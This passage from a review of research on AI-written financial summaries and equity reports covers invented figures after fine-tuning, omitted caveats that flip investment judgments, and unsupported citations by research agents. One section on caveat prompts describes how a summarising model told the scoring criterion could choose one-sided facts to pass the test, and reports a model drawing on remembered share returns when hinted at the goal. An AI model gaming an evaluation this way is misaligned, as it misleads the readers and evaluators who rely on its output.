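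Liu and colleagues also varied the prompt on 120 of the sources. Human summaries won on informativeness 75% of the time when the prompt was a single sentence asking for a summary, 71% when it included guidance on the subject, quality criteria and a format, and 66% when the models also had to list the three to five most important claims before writing. These differences are small, and with so few sources they could partly be chance, but they suggest that better instructions narrow the gap without coming close to closing it.

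### Phrases and figures the model has learned

Stock phrases can appear even when a model is given detailed instructions. In *FiSTECH*, Roychowdhury, Krema and colleagues (2024) at the consultancy Accenture gave GPT-4o tables of business results and told it to write as a financial analyst. Finance experts then struck out the text they did not want. The draft began by describing North America's results as "a mixed landscape of growth and challenges" and ended with a remark about areas for strategic focus. In between were usable facts, such as 3.5% growth in technology services, worth $159,000.

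Roychowdhury and colleagues reported that detailed instructions did not remove wordiness or phrases such as "landscape of growth" from the model's text. Changing the settings that control how freely the model chooses its words did not help, and adding many instructions for turning tables into paragraphs made the text worse. Their evidence is one marked-up draft and a list of observations, so it does not show how often these problems occurred.

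Liu and colleagues found that all five newer models they tested used a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences than the human writers, and followed the order of the source more closely. The models come from five different companies, so the similarity probably reflects something common to how companies now build and train them.

An obvious remedy for the wrong style is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the right one. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested what this does to the figures in a summary. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and prepared three sets of training examples:

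- writing: about 1,000 synthetic examples based on public financial texts, to teach terminology, tone and layout;
- concepts: 500 explanations and question-and-answer pairs about accounting and financial analysis;
- calculation: 2,000 exercises in working out ratios, trends and the like.

They trained one version of the model on the writing examples alone and another on all three sets. They used QLoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the training took little compute.

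All versions then summarised the same 240 short texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from real 10-Ks. Half the texts contained absolute quantities such as sums of money. The other half contained none, though some gave percentages. Li and Liu sorted the unsupported quantities in the summaries by how hard they are to detect:

- overt: an invented amount with a currency marker, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which a simple pattern search can find;
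- covert-explicit: an invented amount without a currency marker, such as "3.3 billion", which a program has to extract and look up in the source;
- covert-implicit: an unsupported claim that implies a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels", or an invented percentage.

The table gives the share of summaries with at least one item of each kind. These figures are not comparable with a hallucination rate, which is the share of claims that are hallucinated.

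| Training added to the model | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| 1,000 writing examples | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| 3,500 writing examples | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| All three sets (3,500 examples) | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

Even the original model's low scores come mostly from false alarms. The pattern search flagged amounts that the model had copied correctly from 10-Ks, and the search for implied quantities flagged phrases such as "remained stable" that were in the source. The paper's abstract gives 98% as the overt share for the model trained on all three sets, but its tables and text give 90.8%.

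Splitting the overt share by type of input shows which results are solid.

| Input | Original model | Writing examples only (1,000) | All three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts (80) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-K excerpts, no amounts (40) | 2.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Synthetic, with amounts (80) | 0% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 10-K excerpts, with amounts (40) | 35.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

The first two rows are the clearest test, because if a text contains no sums of money, any sum in its summary must have come from elsewhere. The fine-tuned models nearly always added one, while the original model almost never did. The last row is the least reliable. Li and Liu concluded from manual inspection that the original model's 35% there was all false alarms, and the rules that produced them may also have inflated the other two figures.

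Li and Liu also conclude that the calculation exercises made fabrication worse. The model trained on all three sets had seen 3,500 examples instead of 1,000, so they trained a control on 3,500 writing examples to check whether the amount of training was the cause. The control's overt share was 64.6%, lower than either other fine-tuned model's. But on synthetic inputs it tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room to invent anything. Li and Liu accept that this makes 64.6% too low, yet they treat the 26-point gap between the control and the model trained on all three sets as unaffected, when it must be too wide for the same reason.

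The effect appears narrower when the results are split by input. The model trained on all three sets did worse than the one trained on only 1,000 writing examples on synthetic inputs with amounts, but the same or better on everything else. Calculation training improved calculation but not the model's choice of when to give a figure. A version trained only on the calculation exercises came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of 50 problems, while the original model did so on none.

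The fine-tuned models often repeated the same invented amounts, which is why Li and Liu call the pattern template injection. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries by the model trained on writing examples alone, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in 50% of those by the model trained on all three sets. Neither appeared in any summary by the original model. The most repeated amounts differed between the fine-tuned models, so they probably come from the training examples.

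One input was an excerpt from Nvidia's 10-K that gave data-centre revenue growth as 142% but included no amounts. The original model paraphrased it correctly. The model trained on writing examples reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income. Its summary sounds like a results announcement, but only the year came from the excerpt.

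According to Li and Liu, the fine-tuned model had learned what a financial summary usually contains and supplied those items when the source did not. They did not trace the figures to particular training examples, but the explanation fits the model's other scores. Its automatic quality score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for extracting key points but fell from 4.7 to 1.6 for summaries. Each score is based on only ten samples. A buyer who looked mainly at tone and layout would probably have preferred the fine-tuned model.

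The study covers one small model, first released in 2023, and a few thousand training examples, many of them synthetic. If most of the writing examples included a line about operating cash flow, the model may simply have learned to write one. Li and Liu suggest that larger models might resist this better, or might invent more plausible figures that are harder to catch. The results are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, but they are a good reason to test a fine-tuned model on texts without figures.

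General models sometimes make the milder mistake of mentioning a common indicator that is missing from their data. In *AI Analyst*, a JPMorgan study, Fons, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and other models to write market reports from share-index data. Some reports referred to the 200-day moving average, which was not in the input. The researchers attributed this to the indicator's common use in long-term analysis.

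Roychowdhury and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and report the opposite of Li and Liu's result, with hallucinations falling by more than half. They first trained the model on public financial reports, then corrected the statements it invented by hand and trained it again on the corrections. Li and Liu's training examples did not indicate when to leave a figure out. The two studies used different models, data and measures, so comparing them cannot show that the corrections caused the different results, but it seems likely that they helped.

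### Measuring specificity

Hope, Hu and Lu built their measure of specificity for risk factors. Software marks the particulars in a text, which are the names of people, places and organisations along with amounts of money, percentages, dates and times. The score is their number relative to the length of the text:

specificity = number of particulars / number of words

The table applies this to three sentences of the invented summary, counting "$520 million" as one particular and two words. The last row adds the missing qualification to sentence (a).

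| Sentence | Particulars | Words | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Revenue rose 4% to $520 million. | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| (b) Revenue rose 6%. | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| (d) The company continues to focus on growth in a changing market. | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Revenue rose 4% to $520 million but would have fallen 2% to $490 million without an acquisition. | 4 | 17 | 0.24 |

The measure catches the empty sentence (d), but it gives the false sentence (b) the same score as the accurate sentence (a) because it counts figures without checking them. It also ranks the most useful sentence below both, since words like "but" and "without" lengthen the text without adding to the score. Single sentences are a harsh test for a measure designed for long passages, where such effects partly average out.

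The fault persists in longer text, however. The false Nvidia summary has four specific details in 40 words, a score of 0.10. The original model's faithful paraphrase has two in 46 words, a score of 0.04, and counting the chip name Hopper as a third raises it only to 0.07. A company that selected or trained models for specificity alone would favour the model that makes up figures. The ratio is useful only after a check has removed the unsupported claims.

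Another test is to swap in a competitor's name and ask whether the sentence would still be true. Sentence (d) is generic because it would be true of almost any company, while (a) is specific because it would be false of nearly all of them. Sentence (b) is false even of the company it describes, so here too the check for support has to come first. A program could run the test by comparing each supported claim with a competitor's filing and counting the claims that both filings support. Accounting researchers similarly measure boilerplate by how much of a filing's wording its industry peers also use.

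One weakness of the swap test is that some shared facts matter. If a new tariff raises costs for every carmaker, a sentence reporting it would fit them all, but an investor would still want to read it. The result also depends on the choice of competitor.

Swapping the whole filing is a better test for template injection than swapping the name. If a system receives another company's filing and the same amount appears in the summary, the amount probably did not come from either filing. Li and Liu recommend a similar test, running a model on many inputs before putting it into use and treating any invented figure that recurs in more than 10% of the outputs as a sign of template injection. This takes little work because nobody has to check claims by hand.

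No one appears to have published a specificity score for AI-written financial text. The nearest measure comes from Fons and colleagues, who divided the number of different words in the market reports by the total number of words. The ratio was between 0.53 and 0.82 within single reports, which indicates a fairly varied vocabulary, but between 0.02 and 0.12 across all the reports of one type by one model. Fons and colleagues take the lower ratios as a sign of "formulaic, template-like language".

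That inference is weak. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, whoever writes it, because common words recur. The reports also covered one-year periods that started a month apart, so successive reports described mostly the same events and could be expected to share wording. There were no human-written reports on the same data for comparison.

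## Accurate summaries that leave out qualifications

Sentence (a) of the invented summary, "Revenue rose 4% to $520 million", is accurate but omits the acquisition, without which revenue would have fallen 2%. A reader who sees only the growth figure will usually assume that the company's existing business grew. Because the summary doesn't state this false claim, a program that checks the summary's claims against the filing won't flag it.

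The mistake grows when the reader bases a forecast on the 4% growth figure, even though the figure is accurate. Another year of 4% growth would bring revenue to about $541 million. A reader who knows about the acquisition, and assumes that the older business shrinks by another 2% while the acquired one again brings in $30 million, expects about $510 million.

Lee and colleagues use the term decontextualisation for summaries that keep a headline fact but drop the caveat or comparison a reader needs to interpret it. For example, a summary may mention that profit doubled but not that the increase came from selling a building, or that orders grew 10% but not that managers had forecast 20%. The hallucination rate doesn't count these omissions, so Lee and colleagues had the same reader judge a company once from the source and once from the summary, and counted how often the two judgments differed.

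### Comparing judgments

The sources were 300 MD&A sections from 10-Qs and 297 earnings-call transcripts, all from S&P 100 companies in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. A model summarized each source in exactly 20 bullet points, which came to a little over 4% of the original length.

The reader was a model too, either Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5, both cheap models. It had to use only the text in front of it and ignore the share price and anything it knew about the company. It then gave three probabilities for the share's total return over the next quarter: bearish (a loss of more than 5%), neutral (anything between −5% and +5%) and bullish (a gain of more than 5%). Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text and took the most probable label as the decision. A decision flip is a change of label between source and summary:

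flip rate = documents whose label changed / all documents

They also measured how far the probabilities moved, using the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ × (|change in P(bearish)| + |change in P(neutral)| + |change in P(bullish)|)

The table shows three invented documents, with the probabilities in the order bearish, neutral, bullish.

| Document | From the source | From the summary | TVD | Flip |
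|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.15 | Yes, neutral to bullish |
| B | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.20 | No |
| C | 0.22, 0.40, 0.38 | 0.22, 0.38, 0.40 | 0.02 | Yes, neutral to bullish |

For document A, the TVD is ½ × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15) = 0.15. The flip rate is 67% (two of three documents), and the average TVD is 0.12. Document B has the largest TVD but doesn't count as a flip because it stayed bullish throughout, while document C counts as a flip despite its very small TVD.

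### How often the judgment changed

A model can give different answers when it reads the same text twice, so the summary does not cause every flip. To measure this, Lee and colleagues had the judges reread the sources. The label changed for 7.0% of MD&A sections and 5.7% of calls. When the judges instead read plain summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, the label changed for 31.5% of MD&A sections and 24.9% of calls. The average TVD rose from 0.050 to 0.153 for MD&A sections and from 0.041 to 0.128 for calls. All four summarising models in the study produced more than twice as many flips as rereading did.

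Length is an obvious possible cause, because twenty bullets is very little space for an MD&A section. Lee and colleagues varied the limit from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 of the documents. The probabilities moved less as the summaries grew, especially between 20 and 40 bullets, but the flip rate stayed well above the rate for rereading. Even 40 bullets is probably less than a tenth of the source, so the test doesn't cover the two- or three-page summary that an analyst might ask for.

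Summarising the source piece by piece made little difference for MD&A sections (30.1%) and was worse for calls (29.8%). LLMLingua, which shortens a text by deleting its least informative words, flipped 49.8% of MD&A sections and 59.7% of calls.

To find out what the summaries left out, Lee and colleagues split the sources into atomic facts and had a model sort them into three kinds. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts, which include caveats, comparisons, causes and offsetting results, change how a reader should interpret a headline. Boilerplate is background. Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&A sections but only 9% in their plain summaries. Summaries of calls lost much less context, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the calls being shorter.

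They then added some of the missing facts to the summaries that had caused flips and had the judge read them again. Adding context facts restored the original decision in 37% of the MD&A flips. Adding the same number of boilerplate facts, or facts drawn at random from the same filing, restored it in 16–19%. For calls, the figures were 33% for context facts and 19–27% for the other two.

The comparison with boilerplate matters because almost any change can reverse a flip like document C's. After allowing for that, the missing context explains about a fifth of the MD&A flips. The labelling may also exaggerate the result. The prompt asked whether the decision model would interpret a headline differently if the fact were removed, and facts chosen this way should affect the judgment more than random ones. The drop from 25% to 9% is less affected by this problem, because it only requires that the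 model apply the labels consistently.

The plain prompt probably caused some of the loss by requiring each bullet to contain exactly one fact or figure. Under that rule, "revenue rose 4%" and "an acquisition contributed $30 million" take up two of the twenty bullets, so the acquisition can be left out to make room for any other fact in the filing. A person would put both in one sentence. An ordinary request for a summary has no such rule, so its flip rate might be lower than 31.5%.

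### Summarising models lean in different directions

The four summarising models shifted the judgments in different ways, which would not happen if compression only lost information at random. For the same company, some models' summaries moved the judgment towards bearish and others towards bullish, and the companies whose judgments moved furthest differed between models. Summaries from any two of the models led the judge to the same decision on about 75% of the documents. Part of the disagreement on the rest is noise, since the judges agreed with themselves only about 90% of the time when they read an identical text.

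An analyst who reads about twenty companies through one tool could therefore pick up the same lean twenty times, and reading more of its summaries would not average it out. Lee and colleagues tested a simple correction by having a model merge the summaries from GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The merged version flipped 25.6% of MD&A sections and 21.7% of calls, compared with 31.5% and 24.9% for GPT-5.4-mini alone.

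### Asking for the caveats

The cheaper of the two main remedies is a better prompt. It keeps the limit of 20 bullets but changes what the model should put in them:

- each number comes with whatever gives it meaning, such as the prior year, the company's guidance or the effect on margins;
- caveats and offsetting evidence go in when they materially change the interpretation, but not mechanically for the sake of balance;
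- the bullets as a whole should lead a reader to the same bearish, neutral or bullish judgment as the full source.

These summaries were about as long as the plain ones, and the flip rate fell by about ten points to 21.2% for MD&A sections and by about three points to 22.1% for calls. The MD&A drop is statistically significant with both judges. The drop for calls could be chance, which would make sense if the plain summaries of calls had already kept most of the context.

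The last instruction in the list makes the result harder to interpret because it reveals to the summarising model exactly how the summary will be tested. A model could improve its flip rate by deciding that a filing is bullish and then choosing twenty facts that point that way. If the judge would also have called the filing bullish, the summary would score perfectly, even though its reader would see only one side of the case.

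There is some evidence that models respond to hints about how their output will be used. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score the business sentiment in earnings calls from −1 to 1. When the prompt disclosed that the score would help to predict the share's return, the scores predicted returns better, but only for the period before the model's training data ended. This suggests that the model was using information about the shares from its training data. Telling the model not to rely on hindsight weakened the effect but did not remove it.

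Cao and colleagues studied numerical scores, not summaries, so the risk for a summarising prompt is an inference. The risk would matter most to a firm that tests such a prompt on old filings, because the model may have learned how those companies' shares performed afterwards. A firm could use only the first two instructions, which don't mention the decision, but Lee and colleagues did not report how much of the improvement those two would produce on their own.

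### An agent that chooses between two summaries

The more elaborate remedy, which Lee and colleagues call agentic context compression, starts from the same prompt and adds a check against the source:

1. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each write a summary using the caveat prompt.
2. An agent looks for points on which the two summaries disagree, or which only one of them covers.
3. For each such point it searches the source for the relevant words and reads a short passage around them. It must make at least four checks of this kind, and it never reads the whole document.
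4. It labels each checked claim as supported, unclear or overclaiming, and each important passage as covered, partly covered or missed.
5. It picks the summary that overclaims less. If they are about equal, it picks the one that covers more.

Checking claims against passages is similar to verifying single claims, but the agent also looks for what a summary has left out. In one earnings call, managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin described the opportunity in Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, as fluid and not yet quantifiable. They had also booked charges on older programmes and would not rule out more. GPT-5.4-mini's summary listed munitions and Golden Dome as the main new upside and omitted the warning. DeepSeek's summary kept both qualifications, and the agent chose it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the call neutral from the source and from DeepSeek's summary, but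 bullish from GPT-5.4-mini's.

The table gives the average flip rate across the two judges.

| What the judge read | MD&A sections | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Merger of two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary from the caveat prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Summary chosen by the agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |

For MD&A sections, the prompt accounts for about ten of the twelve points between the agent's summaries and the plain ones. The agent's further gain is not statistically significant for either type of document. When Lee and colleagues reran the test with five labels instead of three, the prompt alone did slightly better than the agent on MD&A sections (18.7% against 21.3%).

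Choosing between two candidate summaries seems to help somewhat with calls. With Gemini as the judge, the agent's choice flipped 18.5% of calls, compared with 22.2% for a random choice. For calls, the agent cost about twice as much as the prompt, or about three cents per document. A firm that will reuse a summary many times can afford that, so the small and uncertain gain is a better reason to hesitate than the price.

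Lee and colleagues let the agent choose among the candidates but not edit them, because in preliminary experiments its edits tended to break the context that the summaries had preserved, and the judgments drifted further from the source. They give no figures for this. One likely reason is that the agent has seen only a few short passages, so it can't tell which words in a bullet are needed to preserve a qualification. The limit of 20 bullets also means that anything it adds has to replace something else. A person who edits an AI summary after checking two or three passages works under much the same conditions.

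### The source judgment as a benchmark

A flip shows that the judge reached different conclusions from the summary and the source, not that its conclusion from the source was right. The judge is a cheap model that reads one document without the share price or investors' earlier forecasts, and share prices respond mostly to differences from those forecasts.

Liu and Liu (2026) give a more specific reason for doubt in *Reading Is Not Using*. They found that models give less weight to a fact when more text surrounds it. For each of twelve US companies, they wrote a paragraph disclosing a risk, such as being close to breaching a loan condition. They put it into a condensed filing and compared the model's judgment with its judgment when neutral text took the paragraph's place. Then they lengthened the document with accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. This added no information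 about the company, so the risk paragraph's effect on the judgment should have stayed the same.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the models tested, is also one of Lee and colleagues' two judges. When the document grew from 2,000 tokens to 32,000, the effect of the risk paragraph on Gemini's recommendation shrank to about a quarter of its size. Some of this was because Gemini failed to find the paragraph, whose contents it could report for only seven of the twelve companies at that length. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, could still report the contents for all twelve at 128,000 tokens, but at that length the paragraph had no measurable effect on its judgment.

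The MD&A sections in Lee and colleagues' test were shorter than that. If 250 words of summary are about 4% of the source, a typical section has 8,000 tokens or slightly more. At that length, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had lost most of the effect, and a much stronger commercial Qwen model had lost over a third. The comparison is rough, because the rest of a real MD&A section is about the same company and can legitimately change how much a risk matters.

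The judge may give a caveat more weight in a list of 20 bullets than on page 11 of the source. For example, the judge might read the invented company's full MD&A, give the acquisition little weight and call the filing bullish. It might then read a summary that gives the acquisition its own bullet, and call the summary neutral. That counts as a flip against the summary, although most analysts would agree with the neutral rating.

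Lee and colleagues also tested the summaries against real share returns. They fed different versions of the disclosures into a commercial product that forecasts returns and measured how well its ranking of companies matched the ranking of their actual returns over the next quarter. With the agent's summaries, the match was 23.8% better than with plain summaries and 8.3% better than with the full documents. Plain summaries therefore did about 13% worse than the full documents, which supports the idea that flips lose something of value. But if the agent's summaries really beat the full documents, then agreement with the source is not the ideal, and some flips are improvements. Both results are weak evidence, because the test covers three quarters and gives only relative changes, and correlations between forecasts and returns tend to be small and noisy.

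Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) reported in *Bloated Disclosures* that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures explained the market's reaction better than the disclosures themselves. They withdrew the paper in October 2025 because one of them had tried to replicate the key results and could not.

The flip rate also counts a move from bullish to neutral the same as a move from bullish to bearish, though the second would matter far more to an investor. The average TVD of 0.153 for plain MD&A summaries suggests that many flips were modest, since moving from 60% bullish and 15% bearish to 15% bullish and 60% bearish would give a TVD of 0.45. Even so, an investor who holds shares on a bullish view and sells on a neutral one would have acted differently because of the summary.

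### Other models and human readers

Nobody seems to have rerun Lee and colleagues' test with a leading model as the judge. Liu and Liu tested the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in a common arrangement, where a model takes notes on a long document section by section and then decides from the notes alone. The risk paragraph had no effect on the decision at any document length. Even with documents of only 2,000 tokens, the notes omitted the paragraph in all 24 cases, because the model copied revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each section until it ran out of room. The notes also omitted it every time on twelve complete 10-Ks. A small model with a tight limit on its notes is a harsh test, but filling the notes in that order would favour sentence (a) over the acquisition in almost any filing.

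Liu and Liu increased the risk's effect on the recommendation by asking the model a direct question about the risk and placing its short answer immediately before the request for a recommendation, with the full document still in the prompt. With this method, the risk paragraph raised the probability of a "sell" recommendation by 8.5 percentage points at 128,000 tokens, compared with 0.4 points when the model only read the document. Pasting in a word-for-word copy of the paragraph raised it by only 1.3 points.

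The direct question may make the model give the paragraph too much weight. In a 2,000-token document, where the model already used the paragraph without help, the paragraph moved the probability by 3.2 points. With the question, the shift was 12.6 points, about four times as large, and it isn't clear that this is the right amount. The method also works only for a reader who already knows which risk to ask about, such as a lender who checks loan conditions in every filing.

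The effect shrinks less in stronger models. In a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the paragraph's effect fell from 10.5 points at 2,000 tokens to 3.4 at 128,000. The study tested none of the strongest models now available, and Liu and Liu describe their draft as very preliminary. A leading model would probably read an 8,000-token source more reliably than Lee and colleagues' judges did, but it is unclear whether its summaries would also cause fewer flips.

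The best evidence on human readers comes from a study of product reviews. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases, and the bias that affected buyers was positive framing. That rate is close to the flip rates for plain financial summaries, but the two measure different things, so the match is probably a coincidence.

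The people who read product reviews had little reason to doubt a summary and little to lose if it was wrong. A professional analyst can open the filing and often knows the company well enough to remember the acquisition. But Liu and Liu cite an experiment in which using an AI assistant raised investors' confidence in their knowledge more than it improved their judgments, and a reader who feels well informed has less reason to open the filing.

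## AI-written research reports: depth of analysis and support for claims

In an equity research report, the writer forecasts a company's results, estimates what a share is worth, and argues for buying, holding or selling it. This takes more than condensing one document, as a summary does. A report can be shallow, inaccurate or both, and it is long enough for researchers to measure both faults in the same text.

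The example of the invented company shows that a sentence can be analytical without being supported, and vice versa. The filing fully supports "Revenue rose 4% to $520 million", but that sentence contains no analysis. "Price cuts shrank the older business, and another 1% cut would take about $5 million off gross profit" has a cause, a mechanism and a number, but the filing doesn't mention price cuts. A grader who looks only for analysis would therefore rank the two sentences in the opposite order from a checker who looks only for support.

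Most published tests of AI-written reports concern deep research agents, in which a model plans a search, reads web pages and writes a long report with citations. The agent chooses its own sources, so "supported" in these tests usually means that the cited page backs the claim.

### How graders measure depth

Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorgan (2026) compared four such agents with professional analysts in *Deep FinResearch Bench*. They picked 25 S&P 500 companies in technology, finance and health care, and collected reports on each from two research firms, labelled Firm A and Firm B, published shortly before the results for the first two quarters of fiscal 2025. They used a model to extract the structure of each firm's reports, then prompted agents from OpenAI, Google (Gemini), Grok and Perplexity to follow that structure in writing about the same companies and quarters.

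GPT-5 graded the reports as poor (1), fair (2), good (3) or excellent (4) on comprehensiveness, coherence, the quality of the assumptions, and analytical depth. Its instructions for depth were roughly these:

- poor: the report describes results without causes or assumptions;
- fair: it has some causes and assumptions, but does not compare them with benchmarks or test what happens if they are wrong;
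- good: it has clear causes and benchmarked assumptions, with little or no analysis of alternative scenarios;
- excellent: it adds several scenarios with numbers, and conclusions that an investor could act on in each.

An excellent report on the invented company might forecast next year's revenue as $510 million if the older business shrinks by another 2% and $530 million if it recovers by 2%, and then value the share in both cases.

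GPT-5 was also instructed to use only the report's contents, so it could not check whether a stated cause was real. The invented price cuts would earn the same credit for depth as a cause that managers had confirmed.

To test GPT-5 as a grader, eight experts marked 32 of the agents' reports, with at least two experts per report. GPT-5 matched them in 80% of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 31.2%. The correlation between GPT-5's grades and the experts' was 0.67, which is decent for a judgment as loose as depth. But the experts marked only reports by agents, so the comparison between agents and analysts depends on the assumption that GPT-5 grades analysts' reports equally well.

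### Agents against analysts

The table gives the results for reports that followed Firm A's structure. Analysts don't cite their sources the way the agents do, so the last three columns cover only the agents.

| Writer | Overall quality | Depth | Claims the cited page supports | Claims not found on the cited page | Claims with an uncheckable citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 2.60 | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
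| Perplexity | 2.12 | 2.40 | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 2.31 | 3.00 | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 2.60 | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |
| Firm A's analysts | 2.84 | 3.73 | | | |

The analysts were well ahead on depth and coherence. They had no lead on assumptions, where they scored 1.91 and Gemini scored 2.00.

These averages probably come from few reports. Each grade is a whole number, and 25 or 50 whole numbers cannot average 2.73 (Firm A's score for comprehensiveness) or 3.73, while 11 can average either. The large gap in depth is still unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences between agents could be.

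The gap in depth nearly disappears with Firm B, a less prominent research firm. Its analysts scored 2.28 for depth, and the agents scored between 2.08 and 2.24. For the same companies, Gemini scored 3.00 when it followed Firm A's structure and 2.12 when it followed Firm B's. So the depth of an agent's report depends a good deal on the instructions in the prompt, as it does for summaries. These results also don't support a general claim that analysts write deeper reports than agents, since the difference is clear for only one of the two firms.

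Some of Firm A's lead may come from including scenario analysis, a standard section. GPT-5 was instructed to rate a report excellent only if it included scenarios, and an average of 3.73 means that most of Firm A's reports were rated excellent. In one professional report that Haque and colleagues quote, the analysts valued a company at $175 a share if regulators damaged its search business and $266 if its search business stayed dominant. An agent's report gave a single 12-month target of $210. It is easy to ask an agent for a pessimistic and an optimistic case, but it could respond by adding and subtracting 20% from its target, which would look like scenario analysis without explaining what could lead to either price.

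Other differences are harder to fix with a prompt. The agents' reports contained nearly every section that the prompt required, but Haque and colleagues found the same generic forecasting template in reports on different companies. For Apple, the analysts forecast iPhone unit sales and revenue, and built their total revenue forecast partly from these. The agent's table had rows only for total revenue and operating margin, which would suit any company. The whole report is generic in the same way as sentence (d), but a measure of specificity that counts names and figures would miss this because the table is full of figures.

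The agents' reports also contained contradictions. One used a revenue growth rate of 8% a year from 2022 to 2029, but its table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion, which is about 10% a year. Another based a company's valuation on operating margins of 32–34% but forecast margins above 35% for 2028 and 2029. Haque and colleagues guess that this happens because the agents research the sections in parallel and nothing forces the figures to match. They rarely found such contradictions in the professional reports.

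Deeper reasoning ought to produce better forecasts, and the analysts did forecast the main income figures more accurately. Firm A's revenue forecasts were off by 10.6% on average, and the agents' by 18.7% to 24.7%. Across all six measures, however, Grok's average error of 17.5% was almost the same as Firm A's 17.1%, mainly because the analysts' forecasts of free cash flow were off by 52%. The agents may also have had an advantage because they wrote their reports after the analysts had published, in some cases after the companies had announced results. The only safeguard was an instruction to ignore later information. Nearly all their citations complied, but the agents could have read later sources without citing them.

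### A deep report with weak citations

To measure support, Haque and colleagues had GPT-5 extract each report's claims and their citations, between 19 and 27 per report on average. GPT-4.1 then compared each claim with the text of the cited page. When the software could not read the page, GPT-4o looked for it with web search. A full report contains far more than 27 statements, so the check probably missed uncited sentences.

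Haque and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if the cited page does not contain it, which gives rates from 11.2% to 34.1%. Counting unverifiable claims as well, as Guo and colleagues do in their rate for filings, raises the range to 14.0% to 46.8%.

Gemini's agent wrote the deepest reports but ranked third of four on supported claims, which is possible because GPT-5 graded the reasoning without checking the facts behind it. For someone who has to act on a report, however, depth and factual support are connected. Suppose the case for buying a share rests on three cited claims, each with the same independent chance of being supported. All three would be supported about 34% of the time at Gemini's rate of 69.6%, and about 64% of the time at OpenAI's 86.0%. Errors probably cluster in some reports, which would make both figures higher, but an argument with more steps still has more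 steps that could be wrong.

Most of the difference between Gemini and Perplexity comes from links that nobody could check because they were generic, led to pages whose content changes, or did not open. Gemini had slightly fewer claims missing from the cited page than Perplexity (17.3% against 18.5%). The pattern was much stronger with Firm B's structure, where 43.3% of Gemini's claims had an uncheckable citation and only 11.7% were missing from the page. These results don't show that Gemini made up more than its competitors, but its users would have to find the sources themselves, which removes much of the benefit of the citations.

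The results also don't suggest that an agent has to give up support for its claims to gain depth. With Firm B's structure, Perplexity had the highest depth score among the agents, and 81.0% of its claims were supported. Four agents are too few to establish any relationship between the two qualities. A firm choosing among them would have to test both, because it could infer little about one from the ranking on the other.

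The share of claims missing from the cited page also mixes errors of very different importance. Haque and colleagues give three examples:

- One report dated the end of a UK investigation into Amazon to February 2024, but the cited government page gave 3 November. The claim is wrong.
- Another gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as about $35 billion, which is correct. The cited web address led nowhere, and an internet archive had no record that it ever existed.
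- Another gave Amazon's share count as about 10.6 billion, which other evidence supports, but the cited article did not mention it.

Only the first error would mislead an investor. The other two would still matter to a bank that has to document its sources, and they would make a careful reader doubt the rest of the report.

A citation can also support a claim but come from an unreliable source. Haque and colleagues sorted the cited websites into high trust, such as the SEC, Reuters and companies' investor pages, and low trust, such as the social network X. With Firm A's structure, 88% of OpenAI's citations were to high-trust sites, compared with 61% for Gemini and 55% for Grok. One report took the growth of Amazon's advertising revenue from a post on X, although Amazon publishes the figure itself.

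The agents also differed in which kinds of numbers failed the check. For Grok and Perplexity, the largest group was figures from financial statements, which software can look up in a filing. These made up nearly a quarter of each agent's hallucinated numbers. For OpenAI, the largest group, at 31%, was ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, which come from private providers and are harder to confirm.

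### How verifiable the analysts' reports were

Professional reports often lack citations, so Haque and colleagues instead had GPT-5.2 extract the claims and search the web for evidence on each. For Firm A, it verified 75.9% of the claims, found no sufficient evidence for 19.4%, and marked 4.7% as errors.

The analysts' 75.9% and OpenAI's 86.0% don't show that the agent was more reliable, because the two scores measure different things. A claim in an analyst's report passed if evidence for it existed anywhere on the web, while an agent's claim had to be on the page that the agent cited. The claims about Synopsys and Amazon's share count would probably have passed the analysts' test. But analysts use private data and their own estimates, which a web search can't confirm even when they are right.

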